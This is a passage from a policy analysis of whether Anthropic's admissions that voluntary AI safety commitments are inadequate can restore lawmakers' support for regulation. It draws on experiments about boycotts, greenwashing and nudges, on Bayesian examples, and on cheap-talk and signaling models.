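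Druckman and Valdes had expected legislators to lose interest because they would get less credit for a change that came through the market. Respondents did expect voters to give the legislature less credit in the boycott case, but this expectation had almost no correlation with their willingness to act. The researchers therefore thought it more likely that some legislators trusted the market to deal with the problem, which would be close to the substitute reading, or had made some other calculation.

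The Republican legislators became less willing to act, while the Swiss right became, if anything, more supportive of regulation. The Swiss respondents had read that businesses chose to improve, which a conservative might take as a sign that a rule would be reasonable. The Americans had read that activists were trying to force businesses to improve, which a conservative might see as a dispute that government should stay out of. The minimum wage was also already a partisan issue, so few Republicans were likely to support a bill anyway.

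A boycott is an imperfect comparison for Anthropic's RSP, because the company did not adopt the policy under pressure from a consumer campaign. The experiment is more relevant to Anthropic's talk of a "race to the top", which may be most reassuring to legislators who already trust markets. It is unclear whether AI divides legislators along the same lines as the minimum wage, so the party difference may not apply to AI.

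### What happens when someone contradicts the companies

Kolcava's Swiss experiment also tested the effect of telling people that voluntary action is inadequate. A third group read about the companies' efforts and then an accusation, presented as a magazine excerpt, that the companies were greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental virtue. In the packaging version, experts explained that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones, and readers were warned to be wary of companies' green claims.

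The accusation lowered people's rating of the companies' effectiveness by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text. It also made them more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest. But it had little effect on what they wanted government to do. Support for making companies report on their efforts was only 0.16 points higher than among people who had read about the efforts without the accusation, and that difference was statistically weak. Support for legislation to drastically reduce disposable products or gasoline and diesel cars did not differ significantly.

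This is discouraging for Anthropic's reply, because believing the message did little to raise demand for law. The accusation had some effect on right-leaning respondents, adding to the small rise in support that the companies' efforts had already produced. Among left-leaning respondents, it did not raise support above that of the group that read the neutral text.

Some features of the Swiss case may have made opinion unusually hard to move. Plastic waste was a familiar subject, and support for regulating it was already high. People could also respond by changing what they bought. After reading the accusation, respondents in the packaging group put more responsibility on consumers, which may have reduced their demand for law. Few people have firm views about AI safety frameworks, and consumers can't protect themselves from an AI-assisted biological attack by changing what they buy. A warning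 about AI companies might therefore have more effect on support for legislation, although people may also be more open to the companies' reassurance when the subject is less familiar.

Kolcava's respondents did not have to choose between companies and government, and other research suggests that many Swiss citizens would rather combine the two. *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,941 people compared pairs of policies on pesticides or on reducing the financial sector's contribution to climate change. They preferred arrangements with transparency, monitoring, and new legislation if voluntary measures failed. A commitment with such a trigger gives lawmakers a definite point at which to stop relying on it. Anthropic's statements that voluntary commitments are not enough include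 no comparable deadline or test of failure, apart from its 2024 request that governments act within eighteen months.

No company in these experiments said that its own voluntary action was inadequate. The accusation in Kolcava's experiment came from a magazine, and readers could discount it as the work of a hostile journalist. They would find the same criticism harder to dismiss if it came from the company, which has an obvious interest in looking good. But a company that admits its limits may also seem more honest, and people may then trust its voluntary efforts more. Experiments on carbon taxes come closer to testing such an admission, because the researchers told people that a weak measure would achieve little.

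## When a disclaimer should change a lawmaker's mind

When a careful company admits the limits of self-regulation, its conduct gives lawmakers evidence that self-regulation works, and its disclaimer gives them evidence against that. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how strong the disclaimer must be to offset the evidence from the conduct.

### A worked example

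Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that self-regulation is adequate for AI. She can picture 1,000 industries that look the same to her, with self-regulation adequate in 300 and inadequate in 700.

She then learns that the leading company behaves well. Suppose this happens in 80 percent of the industries where self-regulation is adequate and in 40 percent of those where it is not. Then 240 industries with adequate self-regulation and 280 without it match what she has seen, so her estimate of the chance that self-regulation is adequate rises to 240 out of 520, or 46 percent. She is right to raise it, because good conduct is some evidence that companies can manage without a law.

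Now the company says that voluntary commitments are not enough. The lawmaker thinks it would say this 90 percent of the time if self-regulation were inadequate, but also 60 percent of the time if it were adequate, because the statement sounds responsible and is easy to make. That leaves 144 industries where self-regulation is adequate and 252 where it is not. Her belief that self-regulation is adequate falls only to 36 percent, which is still higher than if she had never heard of the company.

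Suppose instead that the company would make the statement only 10 percent of the time if self-regulation were adequate. Then 24 industries with adequate self-regulation remain, compared with 252 where it is inadequate, and her belief that self-regulation is adequate drops to 9 percent. The same statement now leaves her much more in favor of a law than she was at the start.

| What the lawmaker knows | Chance of the disclaimer if self-regulation is adequate | Chance if it is inadequate | Her belief that it is adequate |
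|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the company | | | 30% |
| Good conduct | | | 46% |
| Good conduct and a disclaimer | 60% | 90% | 36% |
| Good conduct and a disclaimer | 45% | 90% | 30% |
| Good conduct and a disclaimer | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, here the chance of seeing the evidence if self-regulation is adequate divided by the chance of seeing it if self-regulation is inadequate. Good conduct has a ratio of 2, so a disclaimer with a ratio of one half exactly cancels it, as in the row with 45 percent. If good conduct had a ratio of 3, the disclaimer would need a ratio of one third.

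Even a clearly worded warning about the limits of voluntary commitments may therefore persuade nobody, if listeners think the company would have said the same thing anyway. Repeating the warning doesn't help much, because ten essays by the same chief executive come from the same motives, and a lawmaker who discounted the first has little reason to be persuaded by the tenth.

The disclaimer also has to reach lawmakers. If only 40 percent of them hear one that exactly cancels the effect of the company's conduct, those lawmakers return to 30 percent while the rest stay at 46, and average belief is still about 40 percent. Even the much stronger disclaimer, which takes a listener down to 9 percent, would lower the average only to about 31 percent if it reached the same share of lawmakers, and the 60 percent who didn't hear it would still be too reassured.

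### Cheap talk, costly signals and statements against interest

In the example, how much the disclaimer should change the lawmaker's mind depends entirely on how often the company would issue it if it were false. Economists have studied this problem as cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not they are true.

Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she will tell Rayco the truth about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she would want it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to have high ability.

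Most speakers are somewhere in between. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different preferences. In their model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and communication can be more informative when their preferences are similar. The interests of AI companies and governments overlap only partly. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned in 2023 that companies' motivations and incentives may diverge from those of their home governments.

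The model suggests that lawmakers can believe an AI company's broad claims more readily than its precise ones. Suppose a company wants some regulation, but slightly less than a lawmaker would want if she had the company's information. It may truthfully say that voluntary commitments are inadequate, because hiding this could lead to weaker regulation than even the company wants. But it has a reason to understate how strict the law should be. A lawmaker could then reasonably believe the company when it says voluntary commitments are no substitute for law, and look elsewhere for advice about where to set the standard.

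Listeners can also ignore cheap talk altogether, which is always consistent with rational behavior in these models. Farrell and Rabin think people usually respond more sensibly, by starting from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

A statement against interest is persuasive because the speaker has few self-serving reasons to make it. If a landlord tells a prospective tenant that the apartment is damp, the tenant can hardly suspect a sales technique. Similarly, a company that expects to lose money and freedom under regulation would seldom call for it unless it believed regulation was necessary. In the worked example, the chance that the company calls for regulation is 60 percent if it believes this and 10 percent if it doesn't.

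A lawmaker learns almost nothing about a company from a disclaimer that any company could easily make. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), 15 leading companies signed the White House's 2023 commitments, which they intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. Every signatory accepted that law might replace the commitments, but a company could accept this whether it wanted such a law or hoped never to see one.

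A speaker who can't convince people with words can try costly acts. But an act separates the sincere from the insincere only if it costs the sincere less. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with an example about education. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and able workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs less able workers 1 and able workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get the education because it leaves them with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Less able workers don't, because it would leave them with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

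Even a large sacrifice would fail this test if it were equally large for every company. Backing a strong bill could pass, because a company that wants the bill loses less if it becomes law than one that only pretends to want it.

The cost of calling for a law also depends on whether the law could pass. If a law would cost a company $100 million and the company's support raises the chance of passage by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost of that support is $100,000. Calling for an ambitious law that no legislature is considering can cost a company almost nothing. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal went far beyond what Washington was considering, so its ambition is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. Support for a bill that might pass next month would be stronger evidence.

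### A leader that would gain from the law

Critics can object that a call for regulation may not be against a leading company's interest, because rules that burden every company can help whichever one finds them easiest to follow. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, worked out when this happens. In his model, two firms can use either a cheap technology that does harm or a more expensive one that doesn't. The harmless technology costs the leader less than it costs its rival.

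In his version with two firms competing over how much to produce, the leader gains from a rule imposing the better technology if its cost advantage over the rival exceeds its own compliance cost. In one of his numerical examples, complying costs the leader one eighth of a unit and the rival a quarter of a unit more than that. Each firm earns 0.111 without the rule. With it, his formulas give the leader 0.141 and the rival 0.016, so the leader's profit rises by 27 percent despite its higher costs.

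Such a leader will praise the rule whether or not it is good policy, and Denicolò calls these announcements cheap talk. If Anthropic were in this position, the lawmaker in the worked example would have to raise her 60 percent figure toward 90 percent. Her belief would then stay near 46 percent, however often the company said that voluntary commitments were inadequate.

Denicolò gives two real cases that fit the pattern. When California tightened its gasoline standards in the 1990s, the oil industry's association fought the rules, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had already developed a cleaner gasoline and asked the state to consider basing the standard on it. The industry became more concentrated afterward. DuPont left an alliance of producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits on CFCs. It held patents on substitutes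 and gained substantial market power when the limits came in. Arco's request resembles Anthropic's hope that its RSP would serve as a prototype for regulation.

The objection is reasonable, but it shows only that the company's word is poor evidence, not that the company is wrong. DuPont profited from the limits on CFCs, and CFCs did damage the ozone layer. A lawmaker who decides that Anthropic would call for regulation whether or not it was needed should set the call aside and look for evidence from people with nothing to gain. She should not conclude that self-regulation is adequate just because a company with an interest says it isn't.

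How much a leading AI company gains from regulation also depends on the rule. The disclosure standard that Anthropic proposed in 2025 would have burdened it very little, and any trouble the rule caused its rivals would have been an advantage. The binding tests it proposed in 2026 could hurt it more, because a government with the power to block releases could block Anthropic's own next model, and a company near the front of the field has a lot to lose from that. Anthropic could still expect to gain if it thought it would pass tests that its rivals would fail. Even so, the 2026 proposal is better evidence than the 2025 one that the company thinks voluntary commitments are inadequate.

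Critics sometimes suspect a careful company of behaving well to avoid a law, and also of asking for a law to hurt its rivals. These suspicions conflict if they concern the same law, but both could be right if the company wants a modest law that burdens its competitors and prevents a stricter one, which is the ceiling reading. Lawmakers can therefore learn more from what a company asks them to require than from how sincerely it asks.

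### Conduct that invites law and conduct that forestalls it

Denicolò's model also gives a reason to welcome good conduct. In the model, the government would regulate if it knew compliance was cheap, but it doubts this, so it does nothing. The leader can't remove that doubt by talking, so it adopts the better technology early and gives up some profit. If this is worthwhile only for a leader with low costs, the government correctly infers that compliance is affordable and regulates.

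The signal becomes less reliable if the leader cares a great deal about future profits. In the numerical example, once the later period counts more than about 1.65 times as much as the earlier one, a leader with high costs will sometimes adopt the technology too. The government may then impose a rule that costs society more than it is worth.

By testing its models for dangerous capabilities and running safeguards against misuse, Anthropic could show that a company can do these things and still compete. That matters if Congress is reluctant to legislate mainly because it fears the cost to American industry. In that case, Anthropic's conduct could lead lawmakers to read its practices as a floor for regulation, even without a disclaimer.

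But in Denicolò's model, the government already knows that self-regulation is not enough. The rival always keeps using the harmful technology until a law stops it, so only the cost of a law is in doubt. This resembles the case in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments where half the industry held out and officials' support for strict rules did not detectably fall. The model fits AI less well as more developers adopt frontier AI frameworks, because their conduct then suggests that a law is unnecessary as well as affordable. A good disclaimer would correct the impression that a law is unnecessary without weakening the impression that it is affordable.

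Other economists have modeled companies that behave well to avoid regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treat consumers who might organize to demand regulation like competitors who might enter a market. Organizing takes money and effort, so firms can deter it by restraining themselves. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and winning it would cost them 4. If firms voluntarily provide 7 of the 10, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of winning it, so consumers would not campaign for it. The researchers also found that firms in the United States cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership in conservation groups.

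Consumers in this example can know that the firms are doing only part of the job and still decide that the rest isn't worth a campaign. They may even be better off, since 7 without a campaign is more than the 6 they would have after paying for one. A disclaimer can change their decision only if they had overestimated what the firms were providing. If the company convinces them that its conduct is really worth 3, the law would add 7, and a campaign that costs 4 makes sense again.

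An AI company's technical knowledge could be most useful here, because outsiders can't easily judge how much risk remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. A disclaimer that estimates this risk gives them information that the bare statement "voluntary commitments are not enough" does not.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds activists and time. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activism helps activists and harms firms. If a regulator is active, firms instead restrain themselves to preempt public regulation, and activism benefits firms and harms activists. An earlier version of the paper explains that activists facing an active regulator boycott firms to make regulation more likely.

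The delay in this model is a problem for Anthropic's reply, because a government can put off regulating without believing that self-regulation is adequate. It may hope that companies will spare it the expense. Telling such a government that voluntary commitments are imperfect doesn't remove its reason to wait. A company would do better to explain the harm that waiting could do.

The two kinds of model differ on what companies want. A firm that behaves well to forestall regulation would prefer no law, while the leader in Denicolò's model may lobby for one. A company's calls for law therefore help show which model fits it, provided the company risks enough by making them to be believed. The passage of a law doesn't show which model fits the company because, as Denicolò concedes, an attempt to forestall regulation may have failed or may have weakened the law. Malhotra reports simulations in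 which the side favoring regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases without self-regulation, but in only 4 percent when every company took substantial voluntary action.

### Whether candor backfires

So far the disclaimer has not changed the lawmaker's view of the company's conduct. But she may see a company that admits its limits as unusually honest, and may then trust its safety work more.

In the worked example, suppose this extra trust raises the likelihood ratio of good conduct from 2 to 3. The weaker disclaimer, with its ratio of two thirds, brings the combined ratio back to 2, so her belief stays at 46 percent, where the conduct alone had put it. If candor raised the ratio to 4, her belief would climb to 53 percent, and the disclaimer would have made matters worse.

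If a company's candor makes it more believable, a consistent lawmaker would also give more weight to its warning that self-regulation is inadequate. Candor backfires only if she trusts the company's conduct more but overlooks the warning. People may well do this, because "this is an honest company" is easier to remember than a qualification about the limits of its policy.

There is some evidence that admissions build trust. In his dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain cites a finding that managers who disclose bad news about future earnings seem more credible, at least in the short term. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that an adviser who discloses a financial interest can also gain trust if people take the disclosure as a sign of honesty.

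The best-known experiment on such disclosures is reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). The researchers had 147 students act as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accuracy. Advisers saw the jars up close and suggested a value. Some advisers, like the estimators, earned more when the estimates were accurate. Others earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to only some of the estimators.

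The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested $16.48 when they had no conflict of interest, $20.16 when they had a hidden one and $24.16 when they had one that the estimators knew about. Disclosure increased the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses by about $2.50, which could have been due to chance and was less than the extra $4 of exaggeration. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

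Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the skepticism they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. The result was similar in a later study in which 261 people estimated house prices. The average suggestion was $236,137 when the adviser's conflict of interest was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed.

Only part of this applies to Anthropic. An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest tells people that the advice may be biased but leaves them to work out how far to correct for it. A company that says voluntary commitments are inadequate gives lawmakers the conclusion, and if it also publishes a legislative proposal, it tells them what to do next. Lawmakers also have staff, hearings and hostile witnesses to help them judge the advice, whereas the students had only a few seconds to look at a jar.

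Other research found that disclosure can increase pressure to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would profit from it. Disclosing this conflict of interest raised the share of people who took the bad advice from 52 to 81 percent. People who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. That discomfort has no obvious counterpart in Congress, because a lawmaker who doubts the RSP and votes for a stricter law is doing what Anthropic says it wants.

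Feeling released from an obligation could matter more. In one of the studies that Loewenstein and colleagues summarize, participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. A company that has told the world not to rely on its promises might find it easier to weaken them. Anthropic explained the limits of acting alone in the same February 2026 revision that dropped the implied pause. That doesn't show that the warning weakened its restraint, because an honest company that had concluded pausing alone was useless would have written much the same thing.

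Some experiments are more encouraging about disclosure, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. In ordinary life, biased advisers often believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise. Safety claims about AI are usually like this. A developer may sincerely overrate its own safeguards, and a lawmaker who watches for dishonesty will miss the error.

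Officials sometimes relax their scrutiny when a company admits its problems. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a study of environmental regulation, Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had committed to police themselves. On average, these facilities also had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean records and undetectable at those with worse ones, so the regulators' trust seems to have been fairly well placed. But they were reducing scrutiny of individual facilities under existing laws. If a legislature trusted Anthropic in the same way and therefore chose not to regulate the whole industry, careless developers could be left with no law to restrain them.

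### Effects that a believed disclaimer leaves in place

A disclaimer works by changing beliefs about whether self-regulation is adequate, but good conduct can also weaken support for a law in other ways. In the earlier example of 100 legislators, the careful company's conduct reduced support for a strong bill from 60 votes to 45. If mistaken beliefs about adequacy account for nine of the 15 lost votes, a disclaimer that every legislator heard and believed would raise support only to 54.

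One of these other effects is that legislators get less political credit for solving a problem that companies already seem to be handling, and a warning may convince a legislator without convincing her voters. This effect may be weaker than it sounds, since credit did little to explain legislators' reluctance in Druckman and Valdes's boycott experiment.

Good conduct also gives opponents of regulation an argument they can use without believing it. A legislator who would vote against any AI bill can tell colleagues that the leading companies already test their models. The bill's sponsor can answer by quoting the company's disclaimer, but she still has to explain why tests that already exist might fail or stop in the future.

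Staff who need to draft a bill quickly can also use the company's policy as a template, borrowing its definitions, thresholds and reporting duties, and the bill may then stay close to company practice. Research on anchoring, the tendency of judgments to stay close to the first number people see, suggests that warnings do little to prevent this. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction, but it made no significant difference.

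He also reports a mock trial in which the plaintiff's lawyer asked some jurors for $15 million to $50 million in damages and others for $50 million to $150 million. The judge told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, the bottom of each range.

Legislators could likewise anchor on the thresholds in a company's safety policy, even after the company has said that the law should go further. A stricter template, such as Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, would give them a different starting point.

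## Experiments on whether admitting a measure is weak restores support for law

Nobody appears to have tested whether a company can restore support for a law by admitting that its own policy is weak. The closest are the carbon tax experiments, in which three behavioral scientists offered people both a mild measure and a strong one.

The mild measure was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding anything or making it much more expensive. Nudges cost governments almost nothing, and critics had long worried that they might replace taxes and mandates. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) recall that they began their experiments after the economist Richard Thaler pointed out that nobody had produced evidence for this worry.

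### A carbon tax with and without an easier option

The strong measure in their experiments was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The nudge was a green energy default, which would require large electricity providers to enroll households in a renewable energy plan but let any household opt out.

In the first experiment, 201 people read about both measures and imagined that they were policymakers. Some could either adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent of them adopted the tax. Others could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and 55 percent of them adopted the tax.

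To test whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once, the researchers offered some participants a default for retirement savings instead of the green energy default. They also stressed the cost of the tax, so support for it started lower than before. Support fell from 45 to 26 percent when people could also adopt the green energy default, but was 44 percent when they could adopt the retirement one. The mild measure reduced support for the tax only when it dealt with the same problem.

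The participants who most resembled lawmakers were 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced public policy. Support for the tax was 76 percent among those who considered it first and 59 percent among those who had already decided on the default. The difference was also statistically significant among the alumni with policy experience. Expertise does not seem to prevent people from misjudging the two policies, since the alumni on average rated the default as slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more.

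### Telling people that the default does little

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein worried that documenting the problem without offering a solution might do more harm than good, so they added a final experiment with 757 online participants. Some considered the tax before the default. The rest considered the default first, and two groups of these participants received extra information.

| What people saw | Support for the tax | Support for the default |
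|---|---|---|
| The tax first | 70% | 78% |
| The default first | 60% | 82% |
| The default first, and that it does little | 72% | 79% |
| The default first, and that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes | 73% | 84% |

Participants learned specifically that the default would have very little impact, because such defaults shift only a fraction of people to green energy and household electricity causes only a small part of carbon emissions. Support for the tax then returned to about its original level.

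Before rounding, support fell by 9 points and recovered by 11. The p-value for the fall, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the order had no effect, was 0.064. This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the earlier experiments make the fall more convincing than the p-value alone does. The recovery had a p-value of 0.024 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 21 points, but no other experiments support it.

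It is also unclear whether support fully recovered. The difference between 72 and 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, so true support could have ended up 7 points below where it began. The warning may have restored all of the lost support or only a small part of it.

The warning lowered people's average rating of the default's effectiveness from 3.13 to 2.44 on a five-point scale. In Kolcava's Swiss experiment, an accusation of greenwashing also lowered people's opinion of the companies' efforts, but it hardly affected their demand for law. The carbon tax participants chose whether to adopt each of two measures against the same problem, one right after the other, which may have made it easier for them to see that if one did little, they needed the other.

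Support for the default barely changed when people learned how weak it was (82 percent without the information and 79 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance). In a press release from Carnegie Mellon University, Ho argued that governments can use nudges without undermining stronger policies if they "set realistic expectations" about the nudges. The small change in support suggests that people would still want Anthropic to keep its RSP if the policy included a blunt disclaimer. This weakens one possible reason for omitting the disclaimer, the fear that it would turn people against the policy.

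Describing how the revenue could reduce other taxes worked about as well as admitting that the default was weak. The researchers did not test the two messages together. AI companies know what safety testing costs them, so a company could do something similar by publishing those costs and showing that a testing law was affordable. This might raise support for the law without the company criticizing its own policy.

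### Doubts about crowding out

A disclaimer can restore only the support for law that a company's good example has taken away, so if mild measures do little to reduce support for strong ones, Anthropic has less support to restore.

No published study seems to have repeated the final experiment, and a recent test of crowding out itself found no such effect. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia lists of ten climate measures, which were either mostly lifestyle changes or mostly government policies. In a second experiment, about 625 Australian adults each rated measures of only one kind or took a science quiz instead. Support for government policies remained high whatever people had seen.

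Ghasemi and colleagues were building on work by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues. *Costly Distractions* had argued that individual and systemic solutions compete for people's limited attention. Ghasemi and colleagues also cite mixed results from other researchers. Sparkman and colleagues, for example, found that recalling past green actions at first reduced support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared, and even reversed, when people reflected on how those actions fitted their values.

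The results may differ partly because Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate ideas, whereas the carbon tax participants could adopt the default. In the experiment with the retirement default, everyone read about a default, but some could adopt only the tax. Support for the tax was 45 percent among those who had read about the green energy default and 44 percent among those who had read about the retirement one. So reading about a mild alternative seems not to have reduced support for the tax, while being able to adopt it did. An RSP already in force is more like an adopted measure than an idea on a list, so the carbon tax result is probably the better guide.

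Sunstein (2023), a legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler, makes a broader objection in *Behavioral Science in the Administrative State*. He thinks "nothing follows" about real policymaking from surveys in which a mild measure lowers support for a strong one. He has worked on more than 2,000 regulations and knows of no case in which a nudge stopped a stronger measure. He finds it more plausible that mild measures alert officials to a problem. For instance, many countries that nudge people to stop smoking also tax cigarettes and restrict smoking in public places.

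Sunstein has seen far more policymaking than any survey participant, and his testimony is a good reason not to assume that a drop in survey support means a lost vote. But he has an interest in defending nudges, and officials are more likely to notice proposals that reach them than proposals that were never written. The smoking example is also a poor match for AI companies, because a government that nudges smokers has already accepted a role in reducing smoking, while a company that restrains itself gives the government a reason not to intervene.

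### How Anthropic's disclaimers differ

The researchers who told people that the green energy default was weak had no obvious stake in a carbon tax. Lawmakers have more reason to discount a warning from Anthropic, which might gain from regulation. This probably weakens Anthropic's disclaimer, though less so when the company asks for a law that could block its own models.

The researchers also gave people facts about the size of the effect. A general disclaimer contains no such facts, which is another reason it is weaker. Anthropic could partly fix this by listing the developers that have no adequate safety policy, or by saying which of its own safeguards no outsider has checked. It can't say what share of the total risk its policy removes, because nobody can measure that the way researchers can measure household electricity use.

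Timing probably matters most. Participants learned that the default was weak just before they decided on the tax. Even people who already knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it when the default was available. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suspect motivated reasoning, in which people who don't want to pay the tax persuade themselves that the easy measure is enough. That is harder to do when they have just been told the measure is weak. A senator who read Amodei's June 2026 essay and voted on a bill six months later would have had plenty of time to persuade herself that voluntary commitments were enough. Anthropic's disclaimer is therefore likely to work better in testimony on a particular bill than in an essay.

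Some differences between the experiment and Anthropic's situation favor Anthropic. The researchers told people that the default was weak but not that the tax was needed, whereas Anthropic has called for a law and described what it should contain. People may also have less firm views about AI testing than about carbon taxes. But nobody in the experiment responded to the researchers by arguing against the tax, and somebody in Congress would argue against an AI law. The results also included only participants who passed an attention check, and busy legislators might pay less attention. The 11-point recovery is therefore probably closer to Anthropic's best case than to the result it should expect.

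### Business leaders and local politicians

The policy school alumni never saw the information about the default's weakness, so the experiments did not test whether such a warning works on people who make policy. To test whether business leaders can persuade such people to support a reform, Poliquin and Hou (2025), in *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*, surveyed 514 local elected politicians in the United States. All of them read that police killings of Black men had increased debate about police reform. Half also read that the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported a registry of police misconduct and stricter standards for "no-knock" warrants, which let officers enter a home without announcing themselves.

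The message had no detectable effect on average support for the two reforms. The estimated effect was 0.0 on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. Democrats became slightly more supportive and Republicans slightly less, but both changes could have been due to chance.

The interval rules out effects larger than about 0.15 standard deviations. That would be about 5 points if officials' answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 35 points. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary action by a whole industry reduced officials' support for strict rules by 9 to 13 points. Even at the top of the interval, a message as effective as the Business Roundtable's would restore only about half of the lost support.

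A company might have more influence when it speaks about its own industry. Chief executives have no special knowledge of policing, and Poliquin and Hou suggest that they may have few advantages as advocates on issues outside their business. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Policymakers Respond to CEO Activism*, Poliquin and Hou add that chief executives may be influential on business matters. Anthropic's staff know how their safeguards work and where they fail, and policymakers often seek that kind of information from executives. But a company also has the most to gain from misleading people about its own industry, which is a reason to doubt what it says despite its expertise.

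The speaker's identity may matter less than one would expect. The Darden School of Business describes another experiment by the same researchers, in which nearly 5,000 people could send their senator a letter supporting abortion rights. Some first read that chief executives supported those rights, some that Democratic politicians or "many people" did, and some read about no supporters. About the same share sent the letter whichever supporters they read about.

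Whether the message gives people new information may matter more. The Business Roundtable mainly gave local politicians an endorsement, on a subject where many of them already had opinions. The carbon tax participants learned facts that changed their estimate of what the mild measure could do. If that explains the different results, Anthropic's technical knowledge will help only when the company includes it in the disclaimer, for example by reporting a test that its safeguards failed. Repeating that the company supports regulation would probably have as little effect as the Business Roundtable's message.

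Poliquin and Hou also found that speaking out can reduce a company's access to politicians. In a second experiment, some politicians read that a chief executive wanted to open a facility in their region. Others also read that the executive had taken positions on social issues that most people in the community found objectionable. The second group was less willing to meet the executive privately, by 1.1 points on a five-point scale. AI regulation is a different kind of issue, but if politicians who oppose it reacted similarly, Anthropic would lose some access by calling for it. That loss would make the call more credible, but Anthropic would reach fewer of the politicians it needed to persuade.

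### The missing experiment

A direct test would ask government officials how strongly they support a law that requires outside testers to approve advanced AI models before release. All of them would read the same short account of the risks and the bill. Researchers would then assign them at random to one of four groups:

- **No policy:** officials read nothing about what AI companies do voluntarily.
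- **Policy alone:** they also read that all the leading developers follow safety policies, with Anthropic's as the example.
- **Company disclaimer:** they also read a statement from Anthropic that these policies are not enough and that the law should require more.
- **Independent disclaimer:** they read the same statement, in the same words, from a body with no financial interest in AI.

The description should cover all the leading developers because officials in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues did not detectably react when only half an industry took part in self-regulation. Each comparison between groups would help answer a different question.

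| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Policy alone and no policy | How much the companies' example reduces support for the law |
| Company disclaimer and policy alone | How much of that support the disclaimer restores |
| Company disclaimer and no policy | How much of the damage remains |
| Independent disclaimer and company disclaimer | How much persuasive force the statement loses because a company makes it |

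Researchers should also ask officials how strongly they support a weaker law that would only make companies publish the policies they already have. If the companies' example raised support for this law and lowered support for binding tests, it would be encouraging officials to treat current practice as the most the law should require. The researchers could then see whether the disclaimer changed this effect.

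The number of officials needed depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. The standard formula for comparing two groups is:

officials per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, at 80 percent. With an assumed standard deviation of 35 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 12.25, or about 190 officials per group. Detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many, about 770 per group.

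The smaller version needs about 770 officials across all four groups, fewer than the 923 whom Malhotra and colleagues surveyed. It could detect a fall in support as large as the one they found, and the effect of a disclaimer that completely reversed that fall. But it would probably miss the 5-point rise from a disclaimer that restored only half of a 10-point fall. The larger version needs nearly 3,100 officials. At the 9 percent response rate that Druckman and Valdes achieved, researchers would have to invite about 34,000. That is several times the number of state legislators in the United States, so they would need to include many local officials.

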